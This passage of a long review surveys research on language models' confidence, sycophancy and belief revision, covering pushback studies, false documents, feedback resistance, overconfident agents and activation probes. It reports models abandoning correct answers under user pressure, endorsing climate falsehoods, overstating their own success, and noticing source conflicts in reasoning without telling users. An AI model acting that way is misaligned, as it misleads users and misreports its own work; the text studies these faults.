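The model became more confident when it could see its first answer, and disagreement lowered its confidence too much. When Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the boost from seeing the answer, disagreement still moved confidence 2.0 times as far as it should have. But the boost was large enough that the model ended up 9 points too confident overall. This made the model look stubborn in those trials even though it was overreacting to disagreement, and the overreaction became clear when the researchers hid its answer.

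In an ordinary chat, the first answer is always visible, which should make the model more likely to keep it, but a user can object repeatedly and more forcefully than a message that reports another model's choice. A system that passes a question to a second model without the first model's answer is closer to the hidden condition. The same model could be easy to sway in such a system even if it is hard to sway in a chat.

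GPT-4o also showed both faults. OpenAI's o1-preview favoured its own answers when it could see them, but its token probabilities were unavailable, so the researchers could not measure how much it overreacted. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact ratios may not hold for newer ones.

### When experts disagree

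The prompt stated how accurate Gemma's adviser was, but users more often give a label, such as "a doctor told me". *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) tested how such labels affected Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1, using 900 yes/no questions on reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement. A typical prompt added that the user had asked nine experts, who had all answered "no". Other prompts attributed the answer to friends or other language models, and the group size varied from one to nine. The reported answer was right half the time.

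The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine advisers had supposedly agreed on it.

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Nine friends influenced the tested models about as much as nine language models did. Without advice, the tested models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong, so agreement among the nine language models raised the error rate by only about five percentage points, while agreement among the experts raised it by about 25.

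In a second experiment, the models being tested saw opposite answers from a person and another language model. They rarely changed their original answer. When the person was an expert, they did so on 7% of the reading and reasoning questions and 13% of the moral ones. When they did change, they moved to the expert's side 91% of the time on reading, 95% on reasoning and 81% on moral judgement. When the person was a friend, they more often moved to the other language model's side. The researchers could also measure Llama's token probabilities on the reading questions. The odds Llama gave to the expert's answer rose about twentyfold even when the expert was wrong.

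Following the experts may have been reasonable, because the models had no way to know that the reported answers were right only half the time. If nine independent experts are each right 80% of the time, the chance that all nine are wrong about a yes/no question is about one in two million. A model that believed the prompt should almost always have followed the experts. The best reason for caution is that a user can claim to have asked nine experts without having asked any. How much weight a model should give the "expert" label therefore depends on how often users report experts accurately, which the experiment did not measure.

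### Correct climate answers under objection

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented the report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 climate conference. In one experiment, researchers disputed correct answers from 15 models. They began with simple disagreement, then claimed expertise, and finally cited invented evidence, according to *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN News article republished by Global Issues. Every model gave up some correct answers, and some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Heath (2026) reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

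About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection. This is a share of the changed answers, not of all the correct ones. If all the disputed answers were right at the start, a fall of 31 to 35 points means the models kept about two thirds of them. Simple disagreement would then account for roughly 25 to 28 points of the fall, and claimed expertise and invented evidence together for the other six or seven.

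The stronger pressures, such as a fake study, came later in the conversations, after the models had already abandoned the answers they gave up most easily. The figures therefore do not show that "I don't think that's right" is more persuasive than a fake study. A fair comparison would require starting some conversations with each type of pressure.

According to the Russian news article *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), the models were equally accurate whether the user claimed to be a climate scientist, a policy adviser or a climate sceptic, until the user began to object. This is compatible with the large effect of the expert label in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiments, because their experts always gave an answer the model could agree with, and a job title alone doesn't provide one.

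The report does not show which models were most reliable in this experiment. Illingworth (2026) points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* that the report names and scores all 33 models in its test of climate knowledge, but gives no results by model for the 15 in this experiment and names only two of them, as examples. The 33 include both small open models and flagship ones, so the average for the 15 could hide large differences.

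Researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M found that enough pushback could make a chatbot repeat an obvious falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat. One of them, Tianyu Jiang, says in TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) that models refuse at first but give in after "a few turns". The university says AI companies have made substantial changes to address sycophancy since the study, which was presented at EMNLP, a language technology conference.

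Counting the turns before a model changes its answer can miss a gradual loss of confidence. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) describes a test that records a model's answer at the start and after the fifth turn, and checks its confidence between persuasive messages.

### Fifty repetitions of the same falsehood

The fiftieth repetition of a claim should have no more effect than the second. University of Arizona researchers tested the effect of repetition in a study published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, using models from early 2025 or earlier. They wrote 100 false statements, such as that a square has five sides, and repeated each one up to 50 times in a conversation. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will agree and misinform*, GPT-3.5 affirmed the false statement in 12.3% of its responses, GPT-4o in under 1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08%.

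GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first but agreed with 18 by the fiftieth repetition. According to Financial Express' *Why AI still gets things wrong, even when it sounds confident*, the model switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same claim in 34 of its 100 conversations. The user only repeated the claim, so no consistent reading of the evidence could justify these reversals.

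The researchers also tried 33 increasingly hostile messages, from calm disagreement to insults. Inc. Russia reports that most models agreed with the falsehoods less often under this pressure than under repetition, with GPT-3.5 falling from 12.3% to 2.6%. Models may be more likely to rebut an argument than 50 identical sentences. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1% to 22.2%, but it often replied with sarcasm, so the researchers could not always tell whether it had agreed.

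The differences between these old models matter more today than the rates. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never gave in to repetition, so a newer model that also resists it has not necessarily improved on them. The climate test, in which models often abandoned correct answers at the first objection, seems much harder.

### Whether newer models hold firm

Most of the direct evidence on late-2026 models is informal. Illingworth tried to reproduce the climate experiment with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false claims and the same three kinds of pressure. Over 27 conversations, only one of the tools gave way. His title suggests that it was ChatGPT, after he claimed to be a scientist. If he divided the conversations equally, each tool had nine. A tool that gave way in 28% of such conversations would still have about a 5% chance of not doing so in any of the nine, so this test can't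 rule out a fairly high rate for the other two.

In TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert*, a journalist made inaccurate claims about climate change to free chatbots, then claimed to be an expert and cited an invented study. ChatGPT began with replies such as "You're partly right", but it kept to the scientific consensus and became blunter as he persisted. When he accused it of being unhelpful and threatened to leave, it apologised for being "too defensive" and said his claims had merit, but it did not fully concede.

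If a model apologizes but keeps its answer, a researcher could grade the response as either capitulation or firmness. A reader who remembers "I owe you an apology" may be left less sure of the facts, even though the model never withdrew them. Tests should therefore score the answer separately from the tone.

Some research also suggests that models are improving. Sokol and colleagues found that several models tested in February 2026 rejected appeals to friendship that had worked on all their predecessors, though sceptical arguments still worked on them. Ashique KhudaBukhsh of the Rochester Institute of Technology pressed models with falsehoods about films and novels. Claude resisted best, followed by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind. He notes that films and novels are self-contained, and that pressure may work differently on subjects that involve real uncertainty or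 expertise.

These results make it likely that the leading assistants now defend well-known facts better than the models of 2024 did. They are consistent with the climate report, whose 15 models may have included much weaker ones, but they provide little evidence about obscure facts. In the Arizona study, ambiguous statements made up 18% of the falsehoods but 23.4% of the cases in which a model agreed with one.

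### Firm about right answers, or about all answers

Nearly all of these tests start with a correct answer and count how often the model abandons it, so a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score. To see why this is a problem, suppose four models each answer 1,000 yes/no questions and get 800 right, and a user then objects to every answer without giving a reason.

| Model's response to objections | Switches when right | Switches when wrong | Right answers afterwards |
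|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0% | 0% | 800 |
| Switches regardless of accuracy | 30% | 30% | 620 |
| Switches mostly when wrong | 10% | 60% | 840 |
| Always switches | 100% | 100% | 200 |

A test has to dispute both right and wrong answers to show that the third model benefits from the objections. If it disputed only right answers, the model that never switches would score best, and if it disputed only wrong ones, the model that always switches would. A model can benefit even when the user offers no evidence, because an objection can prompt it to check its work, and its confidence may indicate which answers are likely to be wrong. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma changed its answer more often when its initial confidence was low.

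How much an objection should count also depends on how likely the answer was to be right. In the climate experiment, the user was wrong every time, but real users presumably object more often to wrong answers. Suppose they object to 40% of a model's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, then 1,000 answers will draw 40 objections to wrong answers and 45 to right ones, so an objection should lower its confidence from 90% to 53%. But if it is 99.99% sure that carbon dioxide is the main driver of climate change, the same objection should lower its confidence only to 99.92%. A model should therefore become much less confident after some objections and only slightly less after others, and a single rate of capitulation can't measure whether it does.

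The same problem arises in training if developers reward a model for resisting false objections to correct answers but never show it a correct objection to a wrong one. The model can then earn the full reward by ignoring all objections. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* includes training models to recognise persuasive tactics while preserving correct responses. A model that ignored every objection would also preserve its correct responses, so preserving them would not show that the model still accepts corrections.

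There is little direct evidence on whether training against sycophancy has made current models stubborn. The Arizona researchers showed models their own earlier replies that affirmed a falsehood and asked them to reconsider. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all their errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been the hardest to mislead, corrected none, but it had made only four errors, and the researchers warn against drawing conclusions from so few. Claude's result looks like the predicted trade-off, but GPT-4o was almost as hard to mislead and still corrected every error.

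Another EMNLP study from October 2026 suggests that developers can avoid the trade-off. According to Clubic's *« Tu as raison »*, four researchers found that the models they studied internally represent flattery, sycophantic agreement and justified agreement separately. They could strengthen or weaken each one with little effect on the other two. In principle, a developer could therefore make a model less likely to agree with false claims without making it reject true ones. But the researchers changed the representations directly, and training that rewards a model for disagreeing might still weaken justified agreement along with sycophantic agreement.

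## New evidence, including evidence of the model's own errors

An objection without evidence gives a model little reason to revise its beliefs, whereas a reliable document, a correct hint or a record of its past failures gives it good reason. Models clearly respond to such evidence, but in some tests they respond to false documents almost as strongly as to true ones, and they often remain nearly as confident after repeated failures as before.

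### When a document contradicts the model

In May 2024, Google's AI search summaries advised people to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. The summaries accurately repeated a forum joke and a satirical article that the search had found. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, use this case to argue against always following retrieved documents. Always trusting what the model learned is no better, because facts change after training and models know little about obscure subjects.

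Whether a model should switch to a document's answer depends on how reliable the document is, as with the adviser in the earlier example. A model that is 90% sure of its answer should switch if such documents are right 95% of the time, but not if they are right only 70% of the time.

Pham Van and Tran tested models on questions paired with facts from the database Wikidata. They changed only the facts, so that one version of each question led to the right answer and another to a wrong one. They scored a right answer +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, and multiplied the average by 100. Without any facts, the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored about −1. Methods that let it use the facts freely scored between 64 and 72 when the facts were right, and between −57 and −74 when the crucial ones were false. The model therefore revised its beliefs about as readily on false evidence as on good evidence.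 When the facts were false, it gave the right answer to only 8.2% of the questions it could answer correctly without them.

A method that scores 70 with correct facts and −65 with false ones would average about 57 if 90% of the documents in a collection were correct, but about −25 if only 30% were. In the second case, the model would do better to ignore the documents and score −1, so no single rule is best for both collections.

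When a document strongly shifts a model's predictions, that shows the two disagree but not which one is right. AdaCAD, an existing method, gives a document more weight the more it shifts those predictions. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B and false facts, it gave the document just as much weight when the model's own answer was right as when it was wrong. On questions that Llama could answer alone, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 70% of the time, compared with 20% for ordinary reading, mostly because it turned abstentions into errors.

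Pham Van and Tran instead have the model write down what it knows about each fact before it answers. This step alone raised Qwen's accuracy from 8.2% to 67% on the questions above. Their full system is also told how often the documents are right. When given the true rate, it did better than every existing method at every mix of right and false documents. In practice, someone would have to estimate that rate. The system also did not help when the model didn't know the answer.

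### Telling the user about the conflict

A model that follows the wrong source does less harm if it mentions that the sources disagree. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested this on five recent models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. They chose 86 exam questions on health, psychology and economics that all five normally answered correctly. For each question, another model wrote a plausible document supporting a wrong answer.

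When the document accompanied the multiple-choice question, the models chose the wrong answer more than half the time. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers most often. Across these questions and two older test sets, only about a third of the replies mentioned a conflict. The models may have interpreted the task as answering from the document, which would excuse some of the wrong answers but not the failure to mention the conflict.

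Replies that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer. This doesn't show that noticing a conflict helps a model do so, because a model that rejects a document also has to explain why. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen mentioned conflicts much more often in their reasoning than in their replies, like the agents that noticed contradictions but didn't report them. Claude mentioned conflicts more often in its replies than in its reasoning.

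Luo and colleagues also asked the models to use the false documents in realistic tasks, such as updating personal notes or drafting an official leaflet. As the documents became more plausible, the share of replies that flagged the problem fell from nearly all to about 25%. Some decline is reasonable, because a plausible document is better evidence than an absurd one. But users are least likely to catch plausible errors themselves. The models also flagged errors about as often in low-stakes tasks as in high-stakes ones. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and was the most likely to correct the claim. Claude refused more often but was less likely to flag the conflict when it complied.

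Developers can also move the decision to revise out of the model. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, built a program that stores a model's answers as beliefs. It accepts a user's correction if the model's confidence in the stored answer is below 75% or if a separate set of documents supports the correction. With the tiny model Qwen2.5-0.5B, it accepted 44% of true corrections to stored beliefs and 15% of false ones. The test used only 60 facts, and several of Cochinescu's planned checks failed. In an unplanned analysis, Cochinescu also found that when the program used token probabilities to decide how confidently to word each answer, its wording was worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.41).

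### Changed premises

Logic puzzles make it easier to say when a model should revise a belief. Suppose a model is told that a guard comes whenever the alarm rings, and that the alarm is ringing. It should conclude that the guard will come. It should withdraw that conclusion if it then learns that the guard comes only when the phone line works, but not if it learns that the alarm is red.

*Belief Revision* (2024) introduced Belief-R, a dataset that tests whether models change a conclusion when new evidence requires it and keep it when the evidence does not. The paper found that the models of the time could not revise their conclusions properly. Those that did better when a conclusion had to change generally did worse when it had to stay the same. A model that changes its answers more readily would show this pattern even if it were no better at recognising when a change is needed.

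A later test has too few questions to show how much models have improved. Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, asked models for a conclusion, made a small change to the premises and asked again. Qwen3-1.7B was right in 20 of 30 cases at first but only 14 after the change. When its conclusion should have changed, it kept the old one 60% of the time. An even smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, declined to answer almost every time. With only 30 cases, chance could account for much of the drop from 20 to 14, and results from models this small are weak evidence about leading ones.

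### Correct feedback on wrong answers

Unlike a false document, which can mislead a model, accurate feedback on its mistakes should only help. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten rounds of such feedback. The feedback came from GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and, for some tasks, the full solution. It explained where the model had gone wrong, and a filter removed the final answer from the explanation. The models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, and the tasks ranged from trivia to competition mathematics.

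Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, even the best models ended 15 to 25 percentage points (about five to seven problems) below the score they could have reached by using all the feedback. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gap was 3 to 8 points. The models did use some of the information in the feedback. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with detailed feedback, 26.7 points more than when told only that its answer was wrong.

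OpenAI's o4-mini then classified the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved in four of the tasks. It attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the task, to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. The 100% figure is for AIME and covers only a few problems. Most of the other failures involved faulty feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of o4-mini's labels on a sample.

Jiang and colleagues call this failure "feedback resistance", but some of it may come from a lack of ability, since a model could accept a correction and still get the next calculation wrong. In one task, the models had to multiply decimal numbers using the rules of a base-16 system, and none got more than 20% right.

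Multiple-choice questions make it easier to distinguish a failure to use feedback from a lack of knowledge. A model that never repeats a rejected answer will find the right one of four options by its fourth attempt, even if it knows nothing about the subject. But the models Jiang and colleagues tested often returned to the same one or two options. When the researchers had two Llama 4 models generate 25 answers and discarded any the models had already tried, accuracy improved, but it remained below what the models could have achieved by making full use of the feedback.

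The evidence doesn't suggest that overconfidence is why models fail to correct their errors. Models that assigned higher token probabilities to their first answers were no less likely to correct them. They had no more trouble with familiar subjects than with obscure ones, and different models failed on different questions.

Models in Jiang and colleagues' experiment repeated wrong answers after ten corrections, while models in other experiments dropped right answers at the first objection. This may be because a user who insists on a false claim supplies the new answer, whereas the models in Jiang and colleagues' experiment had to find it. The experiment also gave feedback only on wrong answers, so it can't show whether a model that used feedback more fully would also accept false feedback.

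More recent results are more encouraging. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared how well models revised faulty replies with and without feedback on the fault. In cases drawn from natural data, a large model fixed 70% of the faults without feedback and 89% with it. For a small model, feedback raised the share from 26% to 53%. Feedback accounts for only part of the large model's 89%, since that model fixed most faults just by trying again.

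### Whether reasoning entrenches the first opinion

A model can also find reasons to change its mind by thinking a question through. If it reasons well, nobody should be able to predict from its first opinion whether its confidence will go up or down.

This follows from Bayes' theorem. Take the earlier model that is 90% sure of its answer and consults an adviser who is right 70% of the time. The chance that the adviser will agree is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, and the model's confidence would then rise to 95.5%. The chance of disagreement is 0.34, and its confidence would then fall to 79.4%. Its expected confidence after hearing the adviser is

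0.66 × 0.955 + 0.34 × 0.794 ≈ 0.90

which is its present confidence. The small, likely gain balances the larger, less likely loss. If the model could expect to be 93% confident on average after the advice, it would already have reason to be 93% confident. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value a martingale.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used this property to test six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The models forecast events, judged whether a conference should accept a paper, and assessed opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. GPT-4o rated how confident the text sounded at each step of the reasoning. The researchers then measured how well a model's confidence before a step predicted the change in confidence that followed.

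The Martingale Score is the slope of that relationship. A perfectly rational reasoner would score zero. At a score of 0.1, a claim that starts at 80% gains an average of six points more than one that starts at 20%, so the gap between them widens. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment.

When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. These figures are for a single step, so the effect can grow over a long chain of reasoning. Prompting the models to think critically barely changed the average, which was 0.072 with the prompt and 0.075 with no prompt. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides of a forecasting question, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero, but debates about papers often showed clear entrenchment.

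Unbiased reasoning can also produce a positive score. If a model's first opinions are too cautious, good reasoning should push its 70% claims towards 90% and its 30% claims towards 10%. For forecasts, however, the evidence suggests that positive scores do reflect bias. Combinations with a score near zero had Brier scores slightly better than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%, while those with a score of about 0.04 did worse than 0.25. The Reddit opinions have no known answers, so nobody can check them this way.

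A score of zero doesn't show that a model reasons well either, because a model that never changed its confidence would also score zero. He et al. concentrated on the models' own reasoning, so their results don't show how the models would treat new evidence from outside.

### Confidence during a task

The same principle applies when a model predicts its own success. As it works, its confidence should rise on some tasks and fall on others, but if it was calibrated at the start, the average over many tasks should stay the same.

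In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models, the newest of which were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models worked on 499 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Each time a model used a tool, the researchers asked the model to estimate the probability that it would succeed. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. The models trained to reason did no better than the others.

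Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures after finishing than after their first step. The Sonnet models improved early on because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve. Their confidence then gradually rose on tasks they would fail, which erased the improvement. For these models, an early estimate could be more useful than one made near the end.

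In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 100 harder software tasks. A separate copy of each model read the work at several points and estimated the chance of success.

| | Actual success | Estimate at 25% of the run | At 50% | At 75% | On seeing the finished code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
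| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates fell by about the same amount in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so the decline is not strong evidence of growing humility. Claude's average estimate dropped below its actual success rate. Its estimates at 75% of the run had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than chance at separating successes from failures. Estimates were much higher for the finished code, but the copy of the model that judged it saw only the task and the code, not the work that produced it.

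Kaddour and colleagues found that telling the judging copy to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the code was correct, reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30. But its estimates fell by 11 points for working code and 12 for faulty code, so it had mostly become more pessimistic about all the code. Rescaling its original estimates reduced the error to 0.01. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for working code and 16 for faulty code, which suggests that it had found some real faults, but 100 tasks were too few to rule out chance. For one small change that failed, the ordinary reviewer had estimated an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs estimated 25%, because it found that another part of the program would leave out the new information.

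### Learning from costly failures

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts to write computer code. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it didn't. It could see its earlier contracts and their results. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted every contract or chose at random would earn about nothing on average, while one that chose perfectly would earn about 50 cents per contract offered.

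Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most contracts at first but only about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and still earned about nothing. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to make money. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, so the ability to learn from failure did not simply grow with general ability.

The successful models already had some ability to recognise which tasks they could do, and this ability improved little. Instead, after a few losses, they required a higher chance of success before accepting a contract. Because Sonnet 3.5 was risk-averse, a small drop in its stated confidence was enough to make it decline many more contracts.

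All the models still expected to succeed more than half the time after eight contracts. Some of this confidence may be reasonable. Suppose a model starts out 90% sure that it can solve 80% of such tasks, with a 10% chance that it can solve only half. It then accepts eight contracts and fails at four, which is about six times as likely if its true rate is 50% as if it is 80%. The probability of the lower rate should rise from 10% to 40%, and the model should expect to succeed at about 68% of new tasks, which is still too high. Eight results can't fully correct a strong mistaken belief, but they should noticeably weaken it, whereas GPT-4.1's confidence barely moved.

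Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances of success. Wang and colleagues, however, found that models kept answering questions even when their stated confidence meant they should abstain. In the contract experiment, models made a decision before attempting the task, whereas a model given an exam question may answer by default. If a model acts on its estimates, correcting its overconfidence should be enough to improve its decisions.

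### People and models after the task

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with chatbots on tasks such as answering trivia questions, predicting American football results and identifying sketches. According to an article from the researchers' university (Bittel, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*), both groups tended to overestimate how well they would do. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates, though not quite far enough, while the chatbots did not lower theirs. On average, Gemini predicted that it would identify 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one, and then estimated that it had identified 14.

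The models in this study are old. The researchers collected the data over two years, and *Memory & Cognition* published the paper in July 2025. A poster by Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie (2024) reports early results from ChatGPT and Bard, which Google renamed Gemini in February 2024. Overconfidence also varied by task. In the poster's results, ChatGPT was well calibrated about football, while people were slightly underconfident. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on models' knowledge of their own abilities, contrasts the study with work by Pavlovic and colleagues, who found models underconfident on a coaching task.

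Kaddour and colleagues come closest to repeating the comparison with newer models, though they tested no people. Even after seeing the finished code, the models they tested predicted at least twice as many successes as there were, so the fault is not limited to the models of 2023 and 2024.

Oppenheimer suggested to Bittel that a chatbot might judge itself better after thousands or millions of trials. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea by giving models access to large records of their own graded work. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the tasks ranged from exam questions to software repair.

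After a model finishes a task and states its confidence, one system finds 50 similar tasks on which the model stated similar confidence and calculates how often it was right. The system also shows the model some of these tasks, each with a lesson the model wrote after learning the result. The model then names any mistake it keeps making and states its confidence again. The system reports the average of this revised confidence and the model's success rate on the 50 tasks. If a model gives 90% confidence on tasks it gets right 60% of the time, then lowers its confidence to 80%, the system reports 70%.

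Zhang and colleagues compared this with asking the model the same question ten times and measuring how often its answers agreed. Their system separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well in 23 of 24 comparisons, and it had much lower calibration error. On agent tasks, withholding the 10% of results with the lowest confidence raised the success rate of the rest by up to 8.7 points. A record from another model usually worked almost as well, except where the two models made different mistakes.

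Half of each estimate is a success rate that the system calculates for the model, so the improvement does not show that the model itself learned to judge its abilities. The method also requires grades for hundreds or thousands of earlier results. That is practical for code that must pass tests, but a chatbot that answers questions from the public rarely receives feedback on which answers were wrong.

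## What models' internal states show about their confidence

A model that keeps predicting success on tasks it fails may contain no information that distinguishes its failures from its successes, or it may contain that information but not use it when stating its confidence. In the second case, a developer would only need to change how the model reports its confidence. Researchers try to determine which is the case by examining the numbers inside the network while it answers.

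The claim that models have this information goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which found that token probabilities could be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. The paper also introduced P(True), for which the model sees a question with a proposed answer and judges whether the answer is correct. P(True) is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, P(True) is 0.75. Another of the paper's measures, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", estimates whether the model can answer a question at all.

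P(True) can also reveal gaps in knowledge that the model fails to detect. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) added up Qwen3-8B's P(True) for several competing answers to the same trivia question. At most one answer could be right, so the total should not exceed 1. For some of the questions the model got wrong, the total was close to 0, which suggests that it detected its lack of knowledge. For others the total was very high, and the average across all the questions it got wrong was higher than across those it got right. When the model lacked knowledge, it tended to assign a high P(True) to several incompatible answers.

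### Reading and changing activations

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for the token, called activations, which later layers use. Google's Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, each of which produces 5,376 activations per token.

A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. To build a probe that predicts whether the model's answer is correct, researchers record its activations on questions with known answers. They then fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is higher when the model is right than when it is wrong. For example, if there were only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, activations of (3, 1) would score 5 and activations of (1, 3) would score −1. The researchers then test the formula on new questions.

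A linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. To find a direction for high confidence, researchers can subtract the average activations in low-confidence cases from the average in high-confidence cases. If adding this direction raises the model's stated confidence, the direction affects its output, whereas a successful probe shows only a correlation.

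The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how closely they align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

### The gap between accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared two directions in a model's activations, one that predicts its accuracy and one that predicts its stated confidence. They had models answer each question 50 times and fitted a probe to predict the share of right answers from activations recorded before the model began to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions correlated at 0.80 with the actual shares, although the prompt never mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the percentage the model gave when asked to rate its chances of getting the problem right before solving it. The cosine similarity between the two directions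 stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

A cosine this small is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular probes can also give correlated readings. Miao and Ungar therefore found ten directions that predicted accuracy and removed them from the activations. The probe for stated confidence still kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power afterward, so the model's stated confidence seems to have depended very little on the signal that predicted its accuracy.

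Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to correct the model's stated confidence. For each problem, they chose a steering strength that should make the model state roughly the chance of success the probe predicted. On mathematics problems, Qwen's stated confidence averaged 66% without steering, 49% at a strength of −0.25 and 36% at −0.5, so a predicted 40% chance of success would call for a strength of about −0.4.

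| | Calibration error without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The average gap between confidence and accuracy on individual problems also fell, from 40 to 9 points for Mistral. The steered percentage is essentially the probe's prediction, which a developer could show to the user directly. The result therefore shows that the activations contain useful information, but not that the model learned to report it.

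Miao and Ungar also asked the models to rate their confidence and solve the problem in one reply. The cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions fell as low as −0.63, whereas it had reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but the name may be misleading, because their published prompt asks for the rating before the solution and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Preparing to solve the problem may have been enough to change how the two directions relate.

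### When a model forms its confidence

A model might work out its confidence only when a user asks for it, or it might do so while answering and retrieve the result later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these possibilities, mainly with Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. In their prompt, a line break followed the answer, and the request for a confidence rating came after it. A token's activations can reflect earlier tokens but never later ones, so the request could not have influenced any confidence signal at the line break.

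Copying the activations at the line break from a question the model had low confidence on into one it had high confidence on lowered its stated confidence, even though the question and answer in the text stayed the same. Copying from another high-confidence question had a smaller effect. Steering at the line break also raised or lowered the stated confidence, but steering at the next token had no effect.

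The researchers then stopped the position that produces the rating from reading certain earlier tokens. When that position could not read the question or answer, the rating changed in about 10% of trials, no more than in a control condition. When it could not read the line break, the rating changed in about 21%. This second result came from a short prompt. With a longer one, blocking access to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the signal reached the rating through the many tokens in between.

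The stored signal is more than a copy of the token probabilities, which explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break in one layer explained 38%. The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. But a confidence signal can form early and still be inaccurate. Gemma's stated confidence, for example, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.71.

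### A circuit that raises confidence in errors

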